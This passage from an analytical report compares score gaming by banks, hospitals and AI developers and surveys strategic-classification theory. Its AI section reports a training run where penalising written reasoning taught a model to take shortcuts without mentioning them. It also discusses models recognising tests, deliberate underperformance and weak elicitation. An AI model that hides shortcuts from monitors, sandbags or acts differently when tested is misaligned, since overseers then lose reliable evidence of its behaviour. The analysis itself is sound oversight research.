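Part of the relief lowers the standard weight for companies without a credit rating if the bank itself estimates their probability of default at 0.5 per cent or less. A low internal estimate can therefore also lower the floor meant to limit that estimate's effect. According to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), making the transitional relief permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033 of the options now under discussion.

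France's bank supervisor wants permanent changes to the EU's output floor, but its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). The French supervisor's deputy head argues that reviews and repairs of banks' models have already dealt with unjustified differences between them (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). This argument has some merit, because the German data end in 2012, before the European Central Bank began a review in 2017 that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets. But supervisors had originally approved those models, and a bank's incentive to underestimate risk returns after a review ends.

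The UK will introduce the floor on 1 January 2027 and raise it in steps to 72.5 per cent in 2030, under rules that the Prudential Regulation Authority completed in January 2026.

The largest American banks already calculate their capital requirement in two ways and must meet the stricter one, as Forvis Mazars' *An Overview of the Modernization of the US Regulatory Capital Framework* explains. In March 2026 regulators proposed replacing this with a single calculation that would remove internal models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud or system failures), according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). A floor would then have little effect on requirements for loans. However, banks could still use internal models for trading, and regulators rejected an output floor there, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul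 of capital framework*.

Banks would still influence their scores under the proposal. The weight for a property loan, for example, would depend on the size of the loan relative to the property's value, so a bank would have a reason to prefer high valuations. On 1 December the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

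## AI developers, evaluation scores and monitors

AI developers are in much the same position as banks that build their own risk models. They train the AI model, choose many of the tests, run them and report the results, and they do not always want a high score. Customers, safety policies and laws all respond to these scores, and OpenAI has proposed adding another score.

| Score | What depends on it | What benefits the developer |
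|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard rating | Publicity and customers | Looking capable |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safeguards needed before release | Looking less capable |
| Computing power used in training | Legal duties in the EU, California and New York | Staying below a threshold |
| Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text | Proposed limits on training | Looking less capable |

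### Capability thresholds

Some developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider too dangerous without stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers test new models for these capabilities and compare the results with their thresholds. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role expected of them.

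A test shows only what the model did under the conditions the developer chose. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, can truthfully report a low score. A loan officer could similarly lower a borrower's risk score by leaving out bad news. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses elicitation separately for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. No public evidence shows that a developer has limited elicitation to stay below a threshold, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

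### Publishing the best of many scores

The evidence is much better for leaderboards, where developers want to look strong. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53 per cent of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of developers could privately test many unreleased versions of a model, publish the best score and withdraw the others. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

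Even if all the versions are equally good, this raises the published score. Suppose that chance moves each version's rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best rating will then exceed the true one by the following amounts, on average:

| Versions tested | Excess of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

Collecting four times as many votes for each version would halve these figures. A rival with an equally good model and one attempt would be 20 points behind the developer that made 27 attempts, which can lower the rival's rank by several places when ratings are close together.

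In practice the versions also differ in quality. If their true ratings vary by as much as the random error does, the best of 27 scores will be about 28 points above the true rating of the average version. Half of that gap is luck, which should disappear once users cast fresh votes on the released model. The rest reflects users' real preference for the version the developer chose.

The organisers replied in 2025 that every developer could submit more versions, so one that submitted fewer was not treated unfairly. Equal access answers part of the complaint, but a small laboratory may be unable to afford 27 versions, and a rating that depends on the number of attempts is still a poor way to compare models.

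Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The downloadable version later came 32nd, a gap too large for random error to explain. The organisers said Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer, and revised their rules that month.

Singh and colleagues found that developers of closed commercial models had another advantage, separate from picking scores. The site showed their models to users more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, so these developers collected more data on what users asked and preferred. In an experiment, even limited additional data from the site improved a model's relative performance by up to 112 per cent on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the same source. This figure measures the benefit of training on data from the site, not the benefit of private testing.

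Such training can make a model better for the people who vote. Singh and colleagues call the result overfitting because the improvement may not carry over to other work. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that these leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, and are a poor measure of performance on long tasks with serious consequences. That limitation would remain even if every developer submitted only one version and published its score.

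### Computing power as a legal threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. It is below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

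*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains the appeal of such thresholds. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators can track. For several years, the size of a run also roughly predicted what the resulting model could do.

A developer could try to stay below the amount of training compute that triggers a law by training a smaller model on better data, or by using more computing power when the model answers questions. Shifting work to later stages of training would help less in California, where the law also counts computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These are predictions, and nobody has publicly documented a developer limiting a training run to escape one of these laws.

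In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many of them far fewer. They included some of the most capable models in the world. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The company attributes this to more efficient training methods, though it could look like avoidance. Two facts support the company's explanation. Many of these runs were well below the threshold, whereas a developer trying to avoid it would have reason to stop just below. Anthropic had also been asking since June for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵. Still, the explanation comes from the company itself, and McCandlish said "most" models, so some may be above the threshold.

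The threshold may therefore miss leading models even if nobody games it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it didn't limit its own research.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Perplexity measures the result of the first stage on text the model has not seen. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to a token that actually came next, then:

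loss = average of −ln *p* over all tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much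 smarter than people AI can get*.

Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It summarises broad ability in one number and reaches a ceiling more slowly than ordinary tests do. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit could apply before that riskier stage of training.

OpenAI also published loss figures for its own models, measured on a fixed sample of its code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. If loss is a fair guide to ability, a limit could start to bind within months.

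### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in return on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The two companies disagree about what to measure but agree on the need to slow down. Anthropic had just announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

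The first drawback is that pretraining loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives Kaplan's figures for four older OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss on Anthropic's measure, even though their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

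The figures show that ranking models by loss alone would misplace some of them. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure leaves out progress outside pretraining, and he proposed combining it with other measures. Kaplan's objection is therefore strongest against a simple cap on perplexity.

His second drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse while leaving the model almost no less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model could be very capable without using the letter Z, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text containing Z, because −ln *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

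Less extreme distortions could matter too. If a model gave the correct token a probability of one in a million in 1 per cent of cases, those cases alone would add about 0.14 to its loss, measured in natural logarithms. If OpenAI's figures use the same measure, that increase would cancel most of a year's progress at the recent pace. Anyone who examined the errors token by token would notice such a crude distortion.

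The harder cases involve changes that a developer might make for good reasons, such as altering how training slows down towards the end or training the model to predict several tokens at once. Either change could raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse. Larsen and colleagues point out that it may be unclear what counts as gaming in such cases. Regulators faced a similar difficulty when hospitals began to record more diagnoses.

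The manipulation cost, in the sense used for hospitals and insurers, is low because nobody buys a model for its pretraining loss. Kaplan argues that a capability score for the finished model would be harder to push down, since the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. This argument is good for general ability but weaker for a narrow dangerous skill, which a developer could leave untested without disappointing many customers.

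The capability score he used is Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. The index jointly estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the group, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A developer that chooses the tests can influence the index, even if it reports every result correctly.

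### Would a limit push developers towards reinforcement learning?

Kaplan's third drawback is that developers could get around a limit that applied only to pretraining. They could put a smaller, cheaper model through much more reinforcement learning, and might even move some ordinary text prediction into that second stage. Capability would continue to rise while the regulated score stayed within the limit. The committee that tightened the rules for balloon pumps in heart patients guarded against the same kind of substitution.

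Kaplan considers heavy reinforcement learning riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, each with tasks and a way to score them. A mistake in one scoring rule can reward the wrong behaviour, and more intensive training strengthens that behaviour. He links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

Anthropic also compared four models that went through the later stages of training together. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This fits Kaplan's view that a stronger pretrained model learns good behaviour more reliably. But Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and the comparison did not test different amounts of reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have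 improved its score.

OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned that better pretraining leaves developers less written reasoning to check. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of trouble, but as pretraining improves, models can complete more tasks without writing the reasoning down. Kaplan accepts that this has happened but replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. That would help only if the remaining text or behaviour still contained enough evidence for a monitor to find.

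The o1 and o3 models show that developers can make large gains from reinforcement learning with nearly the same pretrained ability. Those gains came without any limit on perplexity, so they do not show how much more effort a limit would divert. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, a limit on perplexity alone might not slow progress for long.

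They see another drawback in a limit, which is that developers would still discover better training methods but could not fully use them, so capability could jump if the limit ended, one company broke it or someone stole the methods. Even so, they favour the proposal as a start, because it would slow some development and others could amend the standard after noticing gaming. They add the condition that a reasonable third party must judge compliance, but Pachocki's essay does not name one.

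### When a monitor's verdict enters training

A monitor can read a model's reasoning and flag shortcuts, which are solutions that earn a reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a program might pass its tests without solving the general problem. The reasoning is useful evidence as long as the monitor only observes. Google's post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what can happen when a penalty depends on that reasoning.

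In one small training run, the process that penalised shortcuts had accidentally been able to see the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the company's safety report:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
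| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |

The 61 per cent fall is in how often the related terms appeared, although it is often described as a fall in openly discussed shortcuts. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned probably fell much less. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the features in the last row, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

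A monitor that counted suspicious terms would therefore have shown a large improvement while shortcuts became more common. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have found 89 per cent of all shortcuts at first and 64 per cent later.

Training makes behaviour more likely if it leads to a higher reward. A model can reduce the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, but if it stops taking them, it also loses the reward that successful shortcuts earn. Training can therefore teach the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them, without the model planning this or anyone intending it.

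Google hid the reasoning from the penalty in a similar run, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the other run. But Google analysed an existing run after the fact, and one small run is not enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a leading model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

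The lack of a warning may also mean that nobody has run the right test. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, could control its written reasoning more than any current model, according to a test that did not exist when Google released the model. Google therefore released it without knowing how far it could shape an important source of evidence, though the result does not show that training on the reasoning gave the model this ability.

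### The developer and the model

Meta tested 27 versions of a model, people at the company chose which result to publish, and the company gained from a higher rating. In Google's training run, the model's behaviour changed without any such decision, and Google itself was at risk of being misled. In both cases the score diverged from what it was meant to measure, but only Meta's case is gaming by the institution under supervision.

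The difference affects the remedy. A company that may lose customers or pay a fine has a reason to report honestly. Developers change a model's behaviour mainly through further training, but in Google's run a training penalty caused the problem. A larger penalty of the same kind could make the model mention shortcuts even less often.

Suppose a developer trains a model until a monitor raises few alarms, then presents the low count as evidence of safety. The count is accurate, but the training may have taught the model to hide misbehavior from the monitor. If the developer knows this, it is gaming the score; if not, it has made an honest mistake. Either way, a regulator who sees only the count will be misled. The regulator would also need to know whether the monitor's verdicts had influenced training.

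A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the developer made too little effort to find it, or that the model recognised the test and behaved differently. Models can do this even when the developer is trying to measure their full ability. Google examines deliberate underperformance separately in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

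## The theory of strategic classification

Transplant centres, insurers, banks and AI developers learn how a score works and decide what to change in response. Computer scientists study this situation as strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases, for example into accepted and rejected. In strategic classification, those being classified know the rule and can change their inputs, but doing so takes money or effort. The models are much simpler than a hospital or a bank, but researchers can use them to calculate who gains and who loses when a regulator takes gaming into account.

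### The model

Hardt and colleagues describe a game between a rule-maker, called Jury, and a subject, called Contestant:

1. Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which gives every input either +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected).
2. Contestant, who knows the rule, may change the input from *x* to *y* at a manipulation cost of *c(x, y)*.
3. Jury applies the rule to *y*. The decision is correct if it matches the true label of the original *x*.

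Contestant's best response is the most profitable change:

best response to *x* = the *y* that maximises *f(y)* − *c(x, y)*

Acceptance raises the payoff from −1 to +1, so Contestant will give up anything less than 2 to be accepted. Subjects whom the rule already accepts change nothing, and neither do those who would have to give up too much. Jury moves first and can predict these responses. The strategic maximum is the highest share of correct decisions that any rule can achieve once every subject has responded.

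The main positive result applies to separable costs, which have the form:

*c(x, y)* = the larger of 0 and *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)

The cost of changing from *x* to *y* is the cost of reaching *y* minus a credit for starting at *x*. In the school admissions example, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. With costs like these, Jury can rank inputs by the cost of reaching them and set a cut-off. Hardt and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds a cut-off from labelled examples and comes as close as desired to the strategic maximum. They also prove that, for costs in general, getting close to the maximum is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case.

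These results assume that Jury knows the costs, that subjects know the rule and respond perfectly, and that changing an input never changes the true label. "Strategic Classification" also tests its method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate of the spammers' costs was only roughly right. But the test simulated the spammers' responses, so it does not show that real spammers behave this way.

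### A pass mark of 60

Suppose a subject truly qualifies with a score of 60 or more. Acceptance raises a subject's utility by 1 and each added point lowers it by 0.1, so a subject will add up to ten points to pass, assuming that those who would just break even also do so. If the regulator sets the bar at 60, everyone at 50 or above passes. A regulator who anticipates this sets the bar at 70.

| True score | Bar at 60 | Bar at 70 |
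|---|---|---|
| 45 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 55 | Accepted wrongly, spends 0.5 | Rejected |
| 60 | Accepted, spends nothing | Accepted, spends 1.0 |
| 65 | Accepted, spends nothing | Accepted, spends 0.5 |
| 70 | Accepted, spends nothing | Accepted, spends nothing |

With the bar at 70, every decision is right, but a subject with a true score of 60 now has to add ten points to get the decision it deserves, and doing so uses up the whole benefit of that decision. Medicare's flat cut to private insurers' risk scores has a similar effect, because an insurer that codes like Traditional Medicare is underpaid unless it starts to code more.

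*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines social burden as the average effort or expense that qualified subjects need to be accepted. It proves that any bar more accurate than the one a regulator would choose if nobody gamed also imposes a higher burden. Among the bars worth considering, the most accurate imposes the highest burden, because raising the bar further increases both errors and burden.

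A regulator can also stop part of the way. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the example gives:

| Bar | Subjects wrongly accepted | Average cost to qualified subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | 5% | 0.03 |
| 70 | 0% | 0.125 |

Halving the errors takes only a quarter of the burden needed to remove them all. Milli and colleagues think most regulators should choose an intermediate bar. Their example is an aid organisation after a disaster, where a strict rule would burden desperate people and a lenient one would waste scarce supplies.

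The model assumes that whoever changes the input bears the burden of changing it, but in treatment escalation much of that burden falls on the patient. A heart centre that uses a pump to raise a patient's priority exposes the patient to bleeding and infection, and may give those risks less weight than the patient would. If it does, the burden that deters the centre is smaller than the burden on society, and the centre's spending understates the burden of a strict rule.

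### Unequal costs

If a second institution has to pay 0.2 a point, it can raise a score by only five points. With the bar at 70, its cases with true scores of 65 or higher can pass, but its qualified cases between 60 and 65 cannot. Lowering the bar to 65 lets in those cases, but it also lets in the first institution's unqualified cases between 55 and 60.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. If the rule-maker has to apply the same rule to everyone, the best rule's only mistakes are wrongly accepting members of the group that can raise its scores more easily and wrongly rejecting members of the other group. In the example, a bar of 67 wrongly accepts the first institution's cases from 57 to 60 and wrongly rejects the second's from 60 to 62. Raising the bar from 65 to 70 reduces the wrong acceptances but increases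 the wrong rejections.

Hu and colleagues show that a subsidy meant to help the group with high costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the regulator particularly dislikes wrong rejections and has set the bar at 65. It then pays half of the second institution's costs, which brings them down to 0.1 a point. Both institutions can now move ten points, so the regulator raises the bar to 70 and makes no mistakes. The second institution used to pay nothing for a case at 65 and now pays 0.5, and its cost for a case at 62 rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The first institution also pays more and loses its wrongful acceptances, so only the regulator gains.

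Hu and colleagues wrote about people, such as students who can or cannot afford coaching for a test. Milli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about lending. In 301,536 US credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so raising the score required for a loan would cost them more. The researchers assumed the cost of gaining each point, so the records support the direction of this result but not its size.

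Small institutions will often find gaming harder. A small AI laboratory may be unable to afford 27 private versions of a model, and a small hospital may have few medical coders. A regulator that sets its standard to counter gaming by the best-equipped institutions will therefore tend to exclude deserving cases at the others.

### Directing effort

In the models so far, every change an agent makes is wasteful because the true score stays the same. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study when a rule can direct effort towards something useful.

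In their example, a teacher sees only a test mark and a homework mark. Suppose an hour of cheating adds three points to the test mark, an hour of copying answers adds three to the homework mark, and an hour of study adds two to each. If only the test counts, the student does best by cheating. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds two points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5.

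Study wins because it raises both marks at once. For each mark, divide what an hour of study adds by what an hour of the dishonest alternative adds. The teacher can find weights that make study the best choice if the two fractions add up to at least 1:

2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33

If cheating and copying each added five points, the sum would be only 0.8. Whatever weights the teacher chose, either cheating or copying would add at least 2.5 points to the grade, while studying would add two.

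Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher marks can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too, so a more complicated formula would not help. If every measure is easy enough to game, a regulator therefore has to find new measures or make the existing ones harder to game.

A second measure could improve the hospital readmission penalty, for example. Keeping returning patients under observation instead of readmitting them lowers the readmission rate but adds to the days of care that Medicare counts in a separate measure. Preventing their return improves both measures. A penalty based on both would therefore favour prevention over relabelling, though if the measures were risk-adjusted, hospitals could still improve their results on both by recording more diagnoses.

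### Why improvement is a causal question

To choose the weights, the teacher has to know that studying produces learning and copying does not. Miller and colleagues prove that any method that can reliably find rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover which inputs cause the outcome, so designing good incentives is at least as hard as discovering cause and effect. Past records are often not enough to identify the causes, as in the example of hiring software engineers.

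A regulator has to understand both what causes the outcome and how hard each response is, so keeping only the inputs that cause the outcome is not enough. Suppose a payer scores clinics on their patients' blood sugar readings. The readings reflect how well a clinic controls diabetes but do not cause good control. If false readings are hard to produce, better treatment may be the easiest way to improve the readings, and the score will then encourage it. But if staff can simply type in a lower number, the score will encourage falsification.

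The same problem affects the result on social burden. Milli and colleagues assume that a change costs more the more it raises the subject's probability of truly qualifying. Miller and colleagues show that building such a cost function also requires causal knowledge. Adding a missing diagnosis code costs almost nothing, but it may raise a patient's predicted risk as much as a serious illness would.

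Later work drops the assumption that changes to inputs don't affect the outcome. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) offers a learning method for cases where some of these changes do affect it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) covers subjects who may be unsure of both the rule and the causal relationships.

Uncertainty can also affect the choice between gaming and improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies subjects who can choose manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, or improvement, which takes more. Those close to the threshold choose manipulation. For hospitals, unlike in this model, gaming is probably the safer option as well as the easier one, because a manager can predict quite accurately how an extra diagnosis will change the expected readmission rate, but not whether a follow-up visit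 will keep a patient at home.

### What retraining converges to

A regulator that does not know the costs cannot calculate the right bar in advance. The usual remedy is to refit the rule to new data from time to time. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when a rule is refitted repeatedly. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts, and treat strategic classification as a special case.

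For the first institution, which pays 0.1 a point, suppose that scores are whole numbers and equally common. The regulator starts with a bar of 60, learns afterwards who truly qualified, and changes the bar only if that would have led to fewer mistakes. Subjects with true scores from 50 to 60 all report 60, and only one of those eleven scores qualifies, so the regulator raises the bar to 61. For the same reason, the bar keeps rising one point at a time until it reaches 65. Subjects with true scores from 55 to 65 then report 65, and six of those eleven scores qualify. Rejecting them all would now cause more mistakes than accepting them, so the regulator stops.

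A bar of 70 would get every case right. Many qualified subjects reported 65 when the bar was 65, but they would have raised their reports to meet a bar of 70. The records collected under the lower bar don't show this change, so a bar of 70 seems to reject those subjects and looks less accurate than it is.

Perdomo and colleagues call a rule performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces, like the bar of 65. A performatively optimal rule, such as the bar of 70, has the fewest errors after everyone has responded to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the data a stable rule produces give no reason to change it.

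For smoother problems there is a theorem about when retraining settles down. It uses three quantities:

- ε, how far the data shift when the rule changes slightly
- γ, how strongly the measure of error curves upwards around the best rule
- β, how sensitive the slope of that measure is to changes in the data and the rule.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that rule by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, five rounds leave at most about 3 per cent of the original distance. When ε is small, the stable rule is also close to the optimal one.

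Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app predicts a traffic jam whenever the road was full the day before, and drivers always avoid a predicted jam. The road is then empty, so the app predicts clear traffic, and the next day the road is full again. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that the guarantee no longer holds if any one condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with real credit records, but they chose how strongly borrowers would respond. A regulator cannot learn from the theorem how large ε is for hospitals or banks. Researchers would have to measure it from how these institutions responded to past rule changes.

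Medicare retrains some of its models on gamed records but not others. It refits the readmission model to hospitals' own claims, but it fits the Medicare Advantage formula to data on people in Traditional Medicare, so that formula never adjusts to how Medicare Advantage insurers code diagnoses.

Refitting the formula to the insurers' members would solve only part of the problem. Suppose 100 patients with serious kidney disease each cost $5,000 more than other people, and insurers also record the disease in 50 mild cases that cost nothing extra. The refitted formula would pay $3,333 for each diagnosis. Total payments would match the total extra cost, but an insurer that recorded only serious cases would be $1,667 short on each. Insurers would also still gain $3,333 for each mild case they added.

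### One institution, thousands of records

In the standard model, each subject controls one case and acts alone. An insurer reports for thousands of people, so it can spread a fixed cost over many cases. If a system for finding diagnoses costs $1 million, an insurer that uses it to add 500 diagnoses pays $2,000 for each, and one that adds 50,000 pays $20. With a diagnosis worth about $2,250, as in the earlier diabetes example, the small insurer gains about $125,000 and the large one about $111.5 million.

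An institution with many records may also influence the rule itself if the regulator trains on them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, study groups of users who submit altered data together to influence a platform's model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) allows for several groups at once, and *Sync or Sink* (2025) adds the difficulty of coordinating a group. A company can coordinate more easily because it can instruct its staff. One hospital among thousands has little influence on Medicare's readmission model, but a bank that fits its own model supplies all of the data.

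An institution that submits many records can also have a reason for restraint. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) points out that a university may not notice a few applicants who exaggerate their class rank, but may investigate if many claim to be top of the class. Each applicant ignores the risk to the others. An insurer bears the whole risk because all the false records are its own, so it has a reason to keep them few and scattered. It has much less reason to hold back true diagnoses that raise the payments it receives.

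The fixed threshold is another simplification, because organ waiting lists and readmission penalties compare institutions with one another. If all the institutions raise their scores by ten points, they all spend effort and their ranking stays the same.

### Unknown costs and imperfect responses

Manipulation costs are hard to observe, and the rule can change them. Once Medicare paid for diagnoses, companies had a reason to develop cheaper ways of finding them. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) allows for costs that are uncertain and depend on the weight the rule gives each input. In its numerical tests, a rule designed for such costs was more accurate than one that assumed the rule didn't affect them. A regulator would still need some idea of how the rule changes costs.

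Subjects do not always make the best response. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites evidence that people's manipulation departs substantially from this. Institutions may come closer because they can hire analysts. Even so, most German liver centres did not falsify records, despite the shortage of organs. A model whose cost function included only money and effort would have predicted far more falsification.

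Recent results also differ on how hard the rule-maker's task is, but they are compatible, because a good rule can be simple and still be impossible to find from the available data. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) finds that in a range of settings the best rule needs only one or two cut-offs. A rule with two can make middling signals unattractive, so that subjects sort themselves into more distinct groups. But it may also give a better report a worse decision, which a regulator would struggle to defend. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a very simple class of rules that becomes impossible to learn from examples once subjects respond, even with simple costs.

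Keeping the rule secret would break the assumption that subjects know it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies subjects who must respond without seeing the rule. Secrecy can increase prediction error, and the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* describes the difference in error between a hidden rule and a published one as the "price of opacity". Large institutions can also learn a hidden rule from thousands of past decisions, while small ones have to guess.

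### Rare penalties

The original model has no penalty for getting caught. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add one:

price of gaming = cost of the change + (probability of detection × loss if caught)

The loss from being caught lying includes the acceptance that the subject forfeits. In one example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or falsely report assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses a further 2 if the lie is detected. If the lender detects 5 per cent of false reports, lying has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. At 40 per cent the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at a detection rate of 20 per cent, where both options cost 0.6. At a detection rate of 1 per cent, the loss would have to be 40 for the two options to cost the same.

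The same subjects with the same costs may therefore game one score and improve under another. However, detection in the model depends only on which input a subject falsifies, regardless of how much. In practice, an institution that falsifies a thousand records is easier to catch than one that falsifies ten. The penalty also does not deter institutions from escalating treatment or recording true diagnoses that doctors would ordinarily leave out, since checking the record reveals nothing false.

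### Subjects that influence the rule

In all these models, the rule-maker chooses the rule and the subjects respond to it. Institutions can also lobby for a different rule. Hu and colleagues mention economic research by Esteban and Ray on how wealth and lobbying affect the way governments allocate resources, but the subjects in their own model take the rule as given.

Institutions have more reason than individuals to lobby over the pass mark. If the regulator lowers it from 70 to 65, a single subject for whom each point costs a tenth of the value of acceptance gains at most half that value. An institution with 100,000 cases spread evenly from 0 to 100 gains the equivalent of 5,000 acceptances. If each acceptance is worth $2,000, the institution would profit from the change as long as it spent less than $10 million on lobbying.

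Lobbying can also interfere with retraining. It may be why Medicare dropped its plan to use more recent data in the 2027 payment model for private insurers, though the timing alone does not prove it.

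## Scoring rules that leave less to gain

A regulator that cannot stop institutions from changing an input can still reduce what they gain from it. The bluntest way is to remove the input from the formula, as Medicare's V28 payment model did with angina and malnutrition.

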